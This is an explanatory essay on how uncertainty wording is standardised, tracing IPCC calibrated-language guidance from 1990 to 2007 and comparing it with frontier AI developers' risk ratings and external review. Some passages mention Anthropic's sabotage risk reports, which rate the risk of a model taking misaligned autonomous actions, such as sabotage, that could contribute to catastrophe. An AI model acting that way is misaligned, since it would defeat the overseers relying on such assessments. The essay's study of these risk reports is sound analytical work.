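# How Uncertainty Reporting Standards Change Under External Review, in Climate Assessment and Frontier AI

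## What an uncertainty reporting standard is

An uncertainty reporting standard is a published set of rules for stating, in a technical report, how sure the authors are of their findings. The simplest is a list of words with fixed meanings, so that "likely" means the same range of probabilities on every page. A fuller standard also sets conditions for using each word and requires authors to record how they chose it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses published climate research, calls such words calibrated language. It first gave its authors rules for using these words in 2000 and issued new versions in 2005 and 2010, the 2010 version partly in response to a formal outside review.

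Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, now publicly rate the dangers of their own systems in words such as "very low" and "High". Outside reviewers have begun to check whether the evidence supports those ratings. The IPCC has already been through similar reviews and changed its rules as a result.

### How an IPCC report is made

The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization set up the IPCC in 1988, and it now has 195 member states. Volunteer experts assess published research for the IPCC, which runs no research programme of its own. They work in three groups: Working Group I covers physical science, II covers impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, and III covers mitigation, meaning ways to limit or remove greenhouse gas emissions. For the Seventh Assessment Report, now in preparation, the IPCC (2025) appointed 664 experts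 from 111 countries out of 3,771 nominees, compared with 721 experts for the Sixth.

The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes a procedure in which governments first agree an outline, and authors then write a First Order Draft for outside experts to criticise. Experts and governments together review a Second Order Draft and a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that most officials will read. Each chapter has at least two Review Editors, who check that the authors take account of every comment. Finally, government delegates approve the Summary line by line, in dialogue with the authors. They only "accept" the full report, which means that they endorse it as comprehensive, objective and balanced without negotiating each sentence. The Sixth Assessment drew 206,478 review comments (IPCC, 2024), and authors had to give a written answer to every comment on the first two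 drafts. The Seventh has just begun the same process, with the first expert review of Working Group I's draft scheduled for 10 August to 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026).

Hundreds of people writing about ice sheets, crop yields and carbon taxes do not naturally use "probably" in the same way. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold, in an essay on the IPCC's vocabulary, pointed out that such language varies with the context and the person. An official comparing two chapters therefore cannot tell whether a different adverb reflects a change in the science or only a change of author. Issuing rules does not solve this problem on its own. Author teams adapted the IPCC's first guidance chapter by chapter to suit the literature they were assessing. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, that made scholarly sense but did not help readers understand the findings more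 clearly. The approval session adds further pressure, because delegates can contest any word whose meaning is open.

### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors express uncertainty on two scales. Likelihood is the probability of a defined event or outcome, given as a word tied to a numerical range. Confidence is a judgement of how well founded a finding is. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) told authors to base confidence on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on the degree of agreement. It told them to rate confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high" and not to treat it as a probability. The Sixth Assessment glossary defines confidence more briefly, as the robustness of a finding.

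A coin toss shows the difference between probability and confidence. If someone has tossed a coin a million times and seen heads on about half the tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 50%, and confidence in that figure is very high. If the coin comes from a stranger's pocket, might be weighted and has never been tested, 50% is still the sensible figure because there is no reason to favour either side, but confidence is low because almost no evidence supports it.

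The philosopher Karl Popper used this pair of coins to argue that a degree of belief leaves out part of what a person knows. Myrvold, who connects the example to the IPCC's two scales, suggests comparing how new evidence changes the estimate for each coin. Suppose ten new tosses of each coin give eight heads. A person who began by treating every possible bias as equally credible, and has since seen *h* heads in *n* tosses, should put the probability of heads on the next toss at (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For the untested coin, that is 9/12, or 75%. For the coin already tossed a million times, the estimate moves from 50% to about 50.0003%. This difference matters to someone who is about to place a thousand bets on the same coin, or is wondering whether to pay for more tests first, though someone betting on a single toss can ignore it.

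High confidence therefore does not mean that an event is probable. In its Fourth Assessment, the IPCC (2007) gave the example of high confidence that a tossed coin is about as likely as not to come up heads. It added that authors can have high confidence that two rolls of a die are extremely unlikely to give two sixes. Hardly anyone doubts that the probability of two sixes is one in 36, a little under 3%.

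In the 2010 rules, Mastrandrea and colleagues barred authors from writing "about as likely as not" when they lack knowledge. Authors should instead describe the evidence and agreement, for example as "limited evidence, low agreement", without giving a probability. They should state the likelihood of an event only when their confidence is high or very high, and they may then leave the confidence unmentioned. When a recent IPCC report says "likely" without stating a confidence level, it therefore also implies that the evidence is good enough to support at least high confidence, which a reader who has not seen the rules will miss.

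Authors can also use both scales in one sentence. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) gives the example of the Fifth Assessment's finding on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The assessment rated a value between 1.5°C and 4.5°C likely, with high confidence, and a value above 6°C very unlikely, but with only medium confidence. A planner who saw only "very unlikely" would not have known that the judgement about extreme warming was the less secure of the two.

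Dethier found that even the likelihood words rest on different kinds of statistics. Some use classical statistics, in which a 90% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 90% of repeated uses. Others use Bayesian statistics, in which 90% is the probability that the value lies inside the interval, given the data and some prior assumptions. IPCC authors have at times merged intervals of both kinds into one range and called it "likely". Dethier proposes reading an IPCC likelihood modestly, as a score for how well a claim fits the evidence under the best available method. This lets authors compare studies that used different methods, but it makes it harder to work out what the number means in practice.

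Researchers still disagree about how the two scales should fit together. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) defended their plan for combining them more systematically against a published comment that recommended not adopting it.

### The documents of AI developers

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. It typically defines capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards or further assessment. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy.

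A system card, or model card, is a document in which developers report a model's intended use, test results and risks. They write it for a particular model at release, so it describes what they knew at that time.

A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues for an overall level of risk from its models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, is broader and is organised by threat models, each of which describes a route from an AI system to serious harm. Its argument about sabotage by a model is a series of numbered claims, including one about what an observer would expect given experience with earlier models and the incentives of training, and another about what tests of the model's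 alignment found.

Four people wrote the main text of the pilot report, few enough to agree among themselves on what they mean by "very low". The IPCC's first reason for having a standard, coordination among hundreds of authors, therefore hardly applies to them. But anyone who wants to compare this year's report with last year's, or one company's with another's, needs the terms to keep the same meaning, just as the official with two IPCC chapters does.

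### Four meanings of a risk-level word

A risk-level word is a label, such as "very low", "low" or "High", that sums up an assessment. Suppose an engineer reports that the risk from a dam is "low". The engineer may mean that the probability of harm is low because the wall will almost certainly hold this year, or that the severity is low because a breach would flood only empty pasture. The word may instead describe the strength of the evidence, if the engineer found little sign of trouble, whether in ten years of inspections or in one afternoon. Or it may describe the dam's capacity to cause a flood, if the reservoir is so nearly dry that even a total failure of the wall could not produce one.

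For an AI model the corresponding matters are:

- the chance that it contributes to a catastrophe,
- the size of that catastrophe,
- the quality of the tests and arguments behind the verdict,
- what the model is able to do.

Mastrandrea and colleagues described risk as a function of probability and consequence. Evidence and ability are grounds for estimating risk, not parts of it, and an author who reports either one instead of an estimate has not reported the risk.

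Much of the later dispute comes from mixing these meanings. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, "High" marks a level of capability, so a "High" model behind good safeguards may still be unlikely to cause harm. Anthropic's "very low" reads most naturally as a probability, so the two companies' terms cannot go on one scale. In the full text of the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) weighed the capabilities of its model Claude Opus 4, its behaviour and the safeguards around it, and concluded that the risk of misaligned autonomous actions contributing to later catastrophe was "very low, but not completely negligible". Capability is one of several inputs to that judgement, and the reference to catastrophe already specifies the severity.

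The IPCC's vocabulary can also cause confusion because its confidence scale includes "very low" and "low", which mean that a finding has weak support. In an AI risk report, the same words are reassuring because they mean that the risk is small.

Strength of evidence is the easiest of the four to overlook. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Its rating for automated research and development, the danger that AI speeds up AI research, stayed at "low". But the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) said the company was noticeably less confident in this second rating because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top for the results to be informative. An IPCC author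 could have kept the likelihood and lowered the confidence, but a one-word rating can't show that the evidence for "low" has weakened.

People who work with calibrated language professionally also mix these meanings, either by mistake or because it is useful to them. In 2021, governments met online to approve Working Group I's summary for the Sixth Assessment. The Saudi delegation argued, according to the negotiating record quoted in *Uncertainty*, that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely" and not to "very likely". But the 50% referred to the share of an observed temperature change that was due to one cause, while "very likely" was the probability that the share was that large. The objection treated the size of an effect as its probability. It may have been tactical, since *Uncertainty* presents the delegation's repeated demands for quantification as partly a way to slow the meeting down.

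### Review of a report and review of the rules

External review is examination of a text by people outside the body that wrote it. When they review a single report, they check whether its evidence supports its conclusions. Experts do this when they comment on IPCC drafts, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, did it for Anthropic's pilot report. Anthropic gave METR the passages it had removed from the public version and asked whether removing them was appropriate.

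In a review of the rules, outsiders examine the instructions that authors must follow in every report. The InterAcademy Council, a body created by the world's science academies, did this for the IPCC in 2010. It compared how the three Working Groups graded their evidence and recommended that they all adopt a common qualitative scale.

Reviewing a report cannot replace reviewing the rules it follows, or the reverse. A reviewer can find a report's argument for "very low" persuasive although nobody has settled which probabilities "very low" covers, and the next report may then use the phrase to mean something else. A reviewer of the rules can define every term without learning whether a particular team applied them honestly. The more than 200,000 comments on the Sixth Assessment could lead authors to replace one calibrated word with another, but could not change what the words meant, which the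 2010 guidance note had fixed. The note was reviewed less heavily than the reports it governs, and its first page states that it did not go through the IPCC's formal review.

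## The first attempts to standardise doubt, 1990 to 2001

The IPCC completed two full assessments, in 1990 and 1995, before it gave its authors any rules for expressing uncertainty. Each Working Group chose its own words, and some hardly graded the certainty of their findings.

### Wording before the rules

In the First Assessment Report, only Working Group I, on physical science, systematically told readers which findings it was more sure of. The IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* sorted that group's findings under headings. It listed the natural greenhouse effect and the rise in greenhouse gases from human activity under "We are certain of the following". Under "We calculate with confidence that", it stated that carbon dioxide had caused over half of the enhanced greenhouse effect. Predictions from climate models had their own heading. Under "Our judgement is that", it reported that the world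 had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C in a century and that this could be largely natural variability. Readers could tell from the headings what kind of support a finding had, but not whether a "judgement" was more or less likely to be right than a prediction.

Some chapters used stars to show confidence in their findings. *Equilibrium Climate Change*, by Mitchell, Manabe and colleagues, covered the eventual effects of doubling carbon dioxide and gave findings up to five stars. Confidence was "determined subjectively", based on how far the models agreed, how well the researchers understood the results and how well the models represented the process in question. Warming of the lower atmosphere got five stars, which meant virtual certainty. An increase in global rainfall got four, and extra winter rain in the middle latitudes got two.

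The climate sensitivity range of 1.5 to 4.5°C got three stars. The chapter gave 2.5°C as a best guess, although Mitchell and colleagues reported that most scientists had declined to name a single number. Nobody stated the probability that the true value lay inside the range. The IPCC later acknowledged this omission in its own history of the reports, along with the same omission in the 1990 prediction of 0.2 to 0.5°C of warming per decade. *Uncertainty* describes the group's language in 1990 as close to quantitative, probabilistic statements, which is hard to reconcile with the stars, the headings and the unexplained ranges.

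The other two groups mentioned uncertainties without grading them. In *Agreeing to disagree*, Swart, Bernstein and colleagues (2008) drew on the documents and their own experience as IPCC participants. They found a few sentences about uncertainty in Working Group II's 1990 summary, for example on the difficulty of estimating regional impacts. Working Group III described uncertainty about the future mainly through emissions scenarios.

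In the Second Assessment, Working Group I dropped its graded headings. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* had a separate section headed "There are still many uncertainties", and its best-known finding began "The balance of evidence suggests". According to Swart and colleagues, government delegates and lead authors devised that wording at the approval meeting. The phrase indicates which side the evidence favours but not by how much, so an author who put the probability at 55% and one who put it at 95% could both accept it.

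Working Group II now rated confidence in the main findings of most chapters as "low", "medium" or "high", but did not assign numbers to those words. Working Group III reported ranges from the economic literature.

### Moss and Schneider's seven steps

The final chapter of Working Group I's second report suggested that authors might in future borrow formal methods from decision analysis to set their ranges more consistently. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, helped write that chapter. He and Richard Moss, who directed the office of the US government's global change research programme, then wrote a guidance paper for the Third Assessment. The IPCC issued it in July 2000 in *Guidance Papers on the Cross Cutting Issues of the Third Assessment Report* (Tanaka, Markandya and colleagues, 2000). Reviewers had commented on three earlier versions, but the volume did not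 go through formal IPCC review, and its user's guide described the advice as not binding.

Moss and Schneider started from the vocabulary of earlier reports, which included "almost certain", "probable", "likely", "possible" and "doubtful". No one had defined these words, and chapters used them differently. Undefined words hide disagreement because two authors can both sign a sentence containing "likely" without discovering that one means 60% and the other 95%. Moss and Schneider cited experimental evidence that people give the same word very different meanings, something researchers later tested on the IPCC's own readers. They also observed that when experts write down numerical estimates and compare them, the discussion often moves quickly to the main points of disagreement and can bring up research that some of the experts had not known about.

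They asked authors to take seven steps for each major finding:

1. Identify the factors and uncertainties most likely to affect the finding, and state which factors the authors are taking as given. A chapter on farming might rate its confidence in a change in crop yields for a specified change in climate, without judging how probable that climate is.
2. Document the ranges in the published research and explain what they mean. A range with a two-in-three chance of containing the true value is different from a range that contains two-thirds of the model results.
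3. Decide how precise the finding can be. Sometimes the evidence supports only "increase" or "decrease".
4. Describe the distribution of possible values, starting with the extremes, then the general shape, and finally a best estimate if one is appropriate.
5. Rate the state of knowledge in standard terms.
6. Write a traceable account of how the authors reached the estimate, including the evidence they used, the standards they applied to it and the way they combined different lines of evidence.
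7. Optionally, use formal interviews or questionnaires to obtain probabilities from experts, with help from specialists in such methods.

The order within step four comes from psychology. People who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it and so make their ranges too narrow. Moss and Schneider admitted that psychologists disagreed about how general this overconfidence is, since weather forecasters, bookmakers and tournament bridge players judge probabilities well. But unlike an author estimating the climate of 2100, those people make similar judgements repeatedly and soon learn the results.

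Moss and Schneider also told authors not to average away a real split between experts. Their example was a 1995 survey in which Morgan and Keith asked 16 climate scientists for their probability distributions for climate sensitivity. One scientist's distribution differed so much from the rest that combining all 16 would probably have been inappropriate. In such cases, authors were to present the separate schools of thought and state how much support each had.

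The traceable account had a similar purpose for chains of reasoning. If a conclusion depends on three independent links, each with an 80% chance of being right, the conclusion has only about a 51% chance of being right. When authors rate each link, readers can see which links are weakest.

### Confidence as a probability

For step five, Moss and Schneider defined five levels of confidence by the probability that a finding is correct. "Very high" meant 95% or more, "high" 67 to 95%, "medium" 33 to 67%, "low" 5 to 33%, and "very low" 5% or less.

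This differs from the meaning confidence has had since 2010. If confidence is a probability, "very low confidence" in a claim oddly means being at least 95% sure that it is false. An author who knows almost nothing either way should choose "medium". The two coins described earlier, one tossed a million times and one never tossed, would both get "medium confidence" for heads.

Moss and Schneider saw part of this problem. They pointed out that "global warming could increase El Niño frequency" would get a medium confidence rating simply because authors knew so little, and that the opposite claim would get the same rating. (El Niño is a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that disturbs weather in many regions.) They advised authors to make such claims specific enough to be informative, for example by saying that more than two degrees of warming would increase El Niño frequency substantially,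 a claim in which they had low confidence. Even for a specific claim, however, a rating of "medium" doesn't show whether the authors have weighed a great deal of evidence or have almost none.

Their second set of terms could show it. They placed the amount of evidence on one axis and the level of agreement on the other:

| | Less evidence | More evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher agreement** | Established but incomplete | Well established |
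| **Lower agreement** | Speculative | Competing explanations |

"Competing explanations" covered cases in which different models accounted for different parts of the evidence. "Speculative" covered plausible ideas that had received little attention or that researchers had few ways to test. Moss and Schneider offered these terms to help teams explain why they had chosen a particular level on the numerical scale. They did not want the terms to replace the scale, because the terms do not always correspond to numbers and different teams might apply them differently.

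### Three responses in the Third Assessment

The IPCC's Working Group II followed Moss and Schneider's paper closely in its 2001 report. It reprinted their list of sources of uncertainty and used the five confidence levels throughout, with the evidence-and-agreement terms in some places.

Working Group I made its own scale, which added a "virtually certain" category and described results by likelihood. The IPCC author Martin Manning had noted that physical scientists prefer to treat uncertainty in objective terms such as measurement and repeatability, and Swart and colleagues connect this choice with that preference. The table shows the two scales side by side, with the nearest terms on the same row.

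| Working Group II: confidence | Probability | Working Group I: likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 95% or more | Virtually certain | More than 99% |
| | | Very likely | 90–99% |
| High | 67–95% | Likely | 66–90% |
| Medium | 33–67% | Medium likelihood | 33–66% |
| Low | 5–33% | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| | | Very unlikely | 1–10% |
| Very low | 5% or less | Exceptionally unlikely | Less than 1% |

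Working Group I's scale separates a 4% chance from one below 1%, which matters when the unlikely outcome would be a disaster. On Working Group II's scale both are "very low". The boundaries also fall in different places, so a finding with a 92% chance of being right was "very likely" in Working Group I's report but had only "high" confidence in Working Group II's.

Both scales nevertheless measured much the same thing. In a footnote, Working Group I defined its likelihood words as "judgmental estimates of confidence", and the IPCC did not formally separate likelihood from confidence until its 2005 guidance. Swart and colleagues worried that policymakers would take "likelihood" to be more objective than "confidence", although both reports relied on their authors' judgement.

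One decision shows how much a likelihood word could depend on judgement. Working Group I's authors used observations and models to calculate a probability above 90% that humans had significantly affected the climate, which made the finding "very likely". They then lowered the rating to "likely" because they did not fully trust the models. The caution was reasonable, but the report did not explain it, and the reason became known only after Arthur Petersen, one of Swart's co-authors, studied how the group had written its report. A traceable account, which Moss and Schneider had requested, would have shown readers both the calculated figure and the doubt about the models.

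Working Group I was also inconsistent in its numerical ranges. Most ranges in its summary were 95% intervals, but those for the carbon budget covered about 68%. In a chart of the influences on climate, the meaning of the error bars varied from one bar to the next. The group repeated the 1.5 to 4.5°C range for climate sensitivity, still without a confidence level. The IPCC later cited its own treatment of the much-quoted projection of 1.4 to 5.8°C of warming over the twenty-first century as a "failure in dealing with uncertainty", because the report had not discussed how likely any part of that range was.

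Working Group III, which covered mitigation, rarely used either scale. Its authors, many of them economists, gave ranges of results and explained the assumptions behind them. This covered parts of the first four steps, but not systematically. Some of their reluctance to use the scales had a basis in the guidance. Moss and Schneider had treated the discount rate, which sets how much weight future costs get relative to present ones, as mainly a choice of values. They recommended showing results for several rates, because a probability can't settle which rate is right.

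But ranges can mislead too. The same group's 1995 report had put the damage from each ton of carbon emitted at between $5 and $125. Moss and Schneider pointed out that the report's ranges for economic impacts covered only authors' best guesses. The ranges left out the worse or milder outcomes that those authors also thought possible, so they understated the uncertainty.

Governments approved the combined summary, *Climate Change 2001* (Watson, Albritton and colleagues, 2001), at Wembley that September. How it expressed certainty depended on which Working Group each finding came from.

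Even authors who liked the guidance concentrated on its terms and neglected much of the rest. Swart and colleagues suggest this was partly because IPCC authors are volunteers with other jobs, and a table of words is quick to use. They also suggest that closer study of how each discipline framed its problems might have seemed to threaten that discipline's established methods.

### The dispute over subjective probability

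Many of the probabilities on both scales were at least partly subjective, meaning they stated how strongly the authors believed something given the evidence. Some scientists thought such probabilities had no place in a scientific report. As Moss and Schneider summarised the objection, probabilities should come from long observational records, repeatable trials or many model runs. An advantage of frequencies is that others can check them. The twenty-first century will happen only once, so an expert's "80%" for an event in it may be only an opinion presented as a measurement.

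Moss and Schneider replied that even frequencies are idealised, since no one has an unlimited series of identical, independent trials. They also argued that policymakers need expert judgement at a particular time, whether or not better data will arrive later. Their best argument was that leaving out probabilities does not stop people from using them. Analysts who calculate the costs and benefits of climate policies often need a probability for each outcome, and if the specialists do not provide one, the analysts will make up their own with less knowledge of the subject. This is a good reason to prefer the specialists' estimates, provided that authors label them as subjective, as Moss and Schneider asked. It does not show that the estimates are accurate, and the research Moss and Schneider cited on overconfidence is a reason for caution.

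The argument was sharpest over future emissions. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) described alternative paths for the world economy and deliberately attached no probabilities to them. In 2001, Schneider and, separately, Barrie Pittock and colleagues urged scientists to attach probabilities to climate change scenarios to help policymakers. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the emissions scenarios, argued against it. Swart and colleagues trace the disagreement to the difference between natural systems and human choices. Emissions depend on decisions not yet made, including decisions by governments that read IPCC reports. Assigning a probability to a high-emissions path would therefore partly mean forecasting what those readers will do, and might lead them to treat a choice as a fact of nature.

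That is a strong argument about emissions, but it does not justify giving the range of 1.4 to 5.8°C without a probability. The range combined differences between emissions scenarios with differences between climate models, which reflect uncertainty about physics. Working Group I could have given a probability range for the warming under each scenario without saying how probable the scenario was. Moss and Schneider's first step, stating the assumptions, already allowed for this.

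Lempert and his co-authors (2004) raised a different difficulty, with what they called the "predict-then-act" approach. Analysts using it first assign probabilities to possible futures and then rank policies by expected utility, the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose a sea wall costs $10 million and would prevent a $100 million flood. It is worth building if the chance of the flood is above 10%. If half the experts say 5% and half say 20%, then at their average of 12.5% the wall is worth building, although by half the experts' estimates it is not. A report that printed only the average would hide the disagreement that numbers were supposed to reveal, which is why Moss and Schneider had told authors to show separate schools of thought.

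## Three scales and three practices, 2004 to 2007

Seventy-nine people met for three days in May 2004 at the National University of Ireland in Maynooth to discuss how the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report should express uncertainty. They came from all areas of climate research, from fields that use its results, such as reinsurance, and from research on how people understand risk. The IPCC issued new guidance in July 2005 that drew heavily on their discussions. All three Working Groups received the same four-page guidance, but each applied it differently in its 2007 report.

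### The Maynooth meeting

According to Manning, Petit and colleagues (2004), in *Describing Scientific Uncertainties in Climate Change to Support Analysis of Risk*, the Third Assessment had confused likelihood with confidence. Working Group I defined its likelihood terms as estimates of confidence but meant them as probabilities of outcomes. Working Group II meant confidence to reflect understanding and consensus but sometimes used it for the probability of an outcome. The participants wanted to keep both ideas but separate them, using likelihood for the chance of an outcome and confidence for how far scientists trusted the models or analyses behind a finding.

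The satellite record of atmospheric temperature shows why a probability may not be enough. Researchers had analysed the same measurements in different ways and found trends that differed by more than their estimated errors. Those estimates accounted for noise in the data but not for the possibility that the method of analysis was wrong. Manning and colleagues called this second problem structural uncertainty and warned that groups of experts tend to overlook it. Authors can use a separate confidence rating to report it.

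Participants could not agree whether to give both ratings for the same finding, which some thought would confuse readers. Consistent language throughout the assessment had strong support, and one session thought it should be possible to design a single scale for everyone. But the Working Group II session wanted authors to choose whichever scale they found most comfortable, and the Working Group III session warned that economists and social scientists would struggle with a likelihood scale from the natural sciences.

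The previous assessment's authors also had practical complaints. They had found the "medium" band of 33 to 67% too wide to be useful, and some in Working Group I disliked the wording of qualitative labels such as "speculative". Everyone wanted the new guidance to be short. Lead authors discussed it in the second half of 2004 and, according to Swart and colleagues, tried it in early drafts of their chapters.

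### The guidance of July 2005

The IPCC (2005) gave authors three scales. One, the level of understanding, rated the amount of evidence from "limited" to "much" and the agreement among experts from "low" to "high". Authors were to begin with this scale when discussing a key issue, and could stop there if they had no basis for numbers. If a finding had "high agreement, much evidence", they were to go on to one of the two numerical scales.

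Confidence was the authors' judgement of the chance that a model, an analysis or a statement was correct. The IPCC reserved "low" and "very low" confidence for matters of major concern and asked authors to explain why they used either term.

Likelihood was the probability that a well-defined outcome had occurred or would occur. Authors could derive it from data and models or from expert views. The table shows the two numerical scales, with the nearest terms on the same row.

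| Confidence | Chance of being correct | Likelihood | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| | | Virtually certain | More than 99% |
| Very high | At least 9 in 10 | Very likely | More than 90% |
| High | About 8 in 10 | Likely | More than 66% |
| Medium | About 5 in 10 | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Low | About 2 in 10 | Unlikely | Less than 33% |
| Very low | Less than 1 in 10 | Very unlikely | Less than 10% |
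| | | Exceptionally unlikely | Less than 1% |

Both scales now had a boundary at 90%, which removed one of the mismatches of 2001. But "likely" no longer had an upper limit, so a finding with a 95% probability was both "likely" and "very likely". The middle levels of confidence had also become single values with gaps between them, so an author who was 65% sure had no obvious word to use.

The IPCC also told authors not to use the middle of the likelihood scale to express a lack of knowledge. It gave no such warning about "medium confidence", so that term stayed as ambiguous as it had been in 2000.

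Authors also had to decide how precise a finding could be. The IPCC set out six levels of precision, and at three of them authors could choose between two scales. If authors couldn't tell whether a river's flow would rise or fall, for example, they were asked to explain what it depended on. If they knew the direction of the change, or its size to within a factor of ten, they could rate the finding by level of understanding or by confidence. If they could give a range, they could use confidence or likelihood. For the probability of a particular event, such as a drought, they were asked to use likelihood words or a number, and if they had a full probability distribution, they were asked to present it.

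### One belief, two scales

Suppose a team of authors is 80% sure that summer rainfall in a region will fall by 2050. On the likelihood scale, they can write "Summer rainfall is likely to fall by 2050". On the confidence scale, they can write "Summer rainfall will fall by 2050 (high confidence)". The chance that the second statement is correct is the probability that rainfall falls, so both statements express the same belief. But readers learn from the first that the probability is above 66%, and from the second that it is about 80%. They may also think the choice of scale reflects something about the evidence.

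The two scales overlap because the definition of confidence includes the word "statement". Had the IPCC limited confidence to models and analyses, authors could not have used it for a plain forecast. The scales measure different things when the statement is itself about a probability, as in the IPCC's coin toss example, but most findings in an assessment are not about probabilities.

Working Group I's 2007 report gave different ratings to two similar claims. *Handling uncertainty about climate change*, a commentary from Understanding Uncertainty, a Cambridge University programme on risk, quotes the report's finding of "very high confidence", meaning at least a 90% chance, that human activities since 1750 have had a net warming effect. The report's second chapter made the slightly stronger claim that humans had exerted a substantial warming influence since 1750, yet rated it "extremely likely",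 meaning a chance of more than 95%. *What was the IPCC AR4 Most Certain About?* (Pielke, 2013) reproduces that passage.

In its Summary for Policymakers, Working Group II described it as "likely" that human-caused warming had discernibly influenced many physical and biological systems, then gave "high confidence" to almost the same conclusion. Mastrandrea and Mach (2011) pointed this out in *Treatment of uncertainties in IPCC Assessment Reports*. They allowed that the working group might have intended a distinction, but could not rule out that it had treated the two scales as interchangeable.

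Putting both ratings in one sentence caused a different problem. Working Group II gave high confidence to the statement that the net uptake of carbon by land ecosystems was likely to peak before mid-century and then weaken or reverse. Read literally, this means there is about an 8 in 10 chance that the probability is above 66%. In the other 2 cases in 10, the probability could be anything, even zero. Adding "high confidence" therefore lowers the minimum overall probability from 66% to about 53% (0.8 × 0.66), although few readers would expect those words to weaken a forecast.

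Swart and colleagues recalled the IPCC recommending only one terminology for each issue to avoid this kind of confusion, but the July 2005 text contains no such rule. Mastrandrea and Mach found that the guidance linked confidence with likelihood without explaining how authors should convey the link.

### What each Working Group did

Working Group I mainly used the likelihood scale. A typical finding was that hot extremes, heat waves and heavy precipitation would "very likely" continue to become more frequent. The group also added terms to the scale. The IPCC's 2007 Synthesis Report lists "extremely likely" (above 95%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (below 5%), none of which appeared in the 2005 guidance. The best-known finding, that warming of the climate system was "unequivocal", used a word that was not on any of the scales.

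The group handled doubts about its models in two ways. Its Technical Summary described likelihood as covering uncertainty in measurements and processes, and confidence as generally covering structural uncertainty. But the chapter on the causes of climate change lowered its likelihood ratings to allow for structural uncertainty. If models make an outcome "very likely" but might be missing an important process, authors using the first approach would write "very likely" and add a lower confidence rating, while those using the second would write only "likely". Someone who sees "likely" by itself cannot tell whether the models gave a weak result or the authors distrusted a strong one. In 2001, Working Group I had made such a reduction without telling readers. The 2007 chapter disclosed the practice, though Mastrandrea and Mach noted that it did not specify how large the reductions were.

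Working Group I also finally gave a probability for climate sensitivity. It judged a value between 2 and 4.5°C "likely", with a best estimate of about 3°C, and a value below 1.5°C "very unlikely". But it wrote only that values substantially above 4.5°C "cannot be excluded". These ratings were consistent with any probability from zero to almost 34% that the true value was above 4.5°C. Such high values matter most to someone planning for the worst, but they received no likelihood rating. Mastrandrea and Mach suggest that the authors had little confidence in any probability for them. If so, the authors could have used the confidence scale to report that.

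Working Group II relied mostly on confidence, which was often the more natural choice because much of its evidence did not come from large sets of model runs. It gave "high confidence" to the finding that developing countries would find it harder than developed countries to adapt their coasts. When it did use likelihood, its terms had slightly different meanings from Working Group I's. The IPCC's Technical Summary for Working Group II defined "likely" as 66 to 90% and "very likely" as 90 to 99%, restoring the upper limits that the 2005 guidance had removed. Working Group II therefore could not call a finding with a 95% probability "likely", as Working Group I in principle could.

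Working Group III used only the level-of-understanding scale and added a "medium" step for both evidence and agreement. This was still a change from 2001, when most of its authors had ignored the guidance. Swart and colleagues credit the change to "continuous encouragement" from the IPCC's leadership. A typical finding was that global greenhouse gas emissions would continue to grow over the next few decades under current policies ("high agreement, much evidence").

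The Synthesis Report combined findings from the Working Groups. It generally kept the wording of the group that had supplied each finding, so readers moved between scales from one topic to the next. When it merged findings from several groups, it sometimes removed the uncertainty terms.

### Working Group III's reasons for avoiding numbers

Swart and colleagues argued that these differences were legitimate. Three of the four had contributed to Working Group III's 2007 report, so they were partly defending their own group's practice. But the difference in subject matter they described was real. In the 2001 reports, "choice" appeared almost three times as often in Working Group III's volume as in Working Group II's, and "uncertain" appeared about three times as often in Working Group I's volume as in Working Group III's.

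Their main reason was that it is hard to assign probabilities to human choices. In a physical system the past determines the future, but people also act on goals for the future and can change course when they learn where they are heading. Swart and colleagues gave the example of American cars, whose engines had become steadily more efficient. The gains went into larger, more powerful and more luxurious vehicles, and fuel use did not fall, so a correct forecast of engine efficiency could still have led to a wrong forecast of fuel use. The 2005 guidance partly supported this argument by listing human behaviour as a source of unpredictability and suggesting scenarios for dealing with it. But it put political systems in the same category as chaotic physical systems, and Swart and colleagues complained that it did not properly separate human choice from uncertainty about nature.

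The argument is convincing for a forecast of what governments will decide, but weaker for the finding about growing emissions, because that finding applies only "under current policies", which removes the decision that is hardest to predict. The remaining uncertainty is about matters such as population, economic growth and technology, and participants at Maynooth had recommended that authors consider probability distributions for these drivers of emissions. The car example is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because a habit that has lasted for years is evidence about what buyers will do next. Working Group II had rated its confidence that developing countries would find coastal adaptation harder, although that also depends on human decisions.

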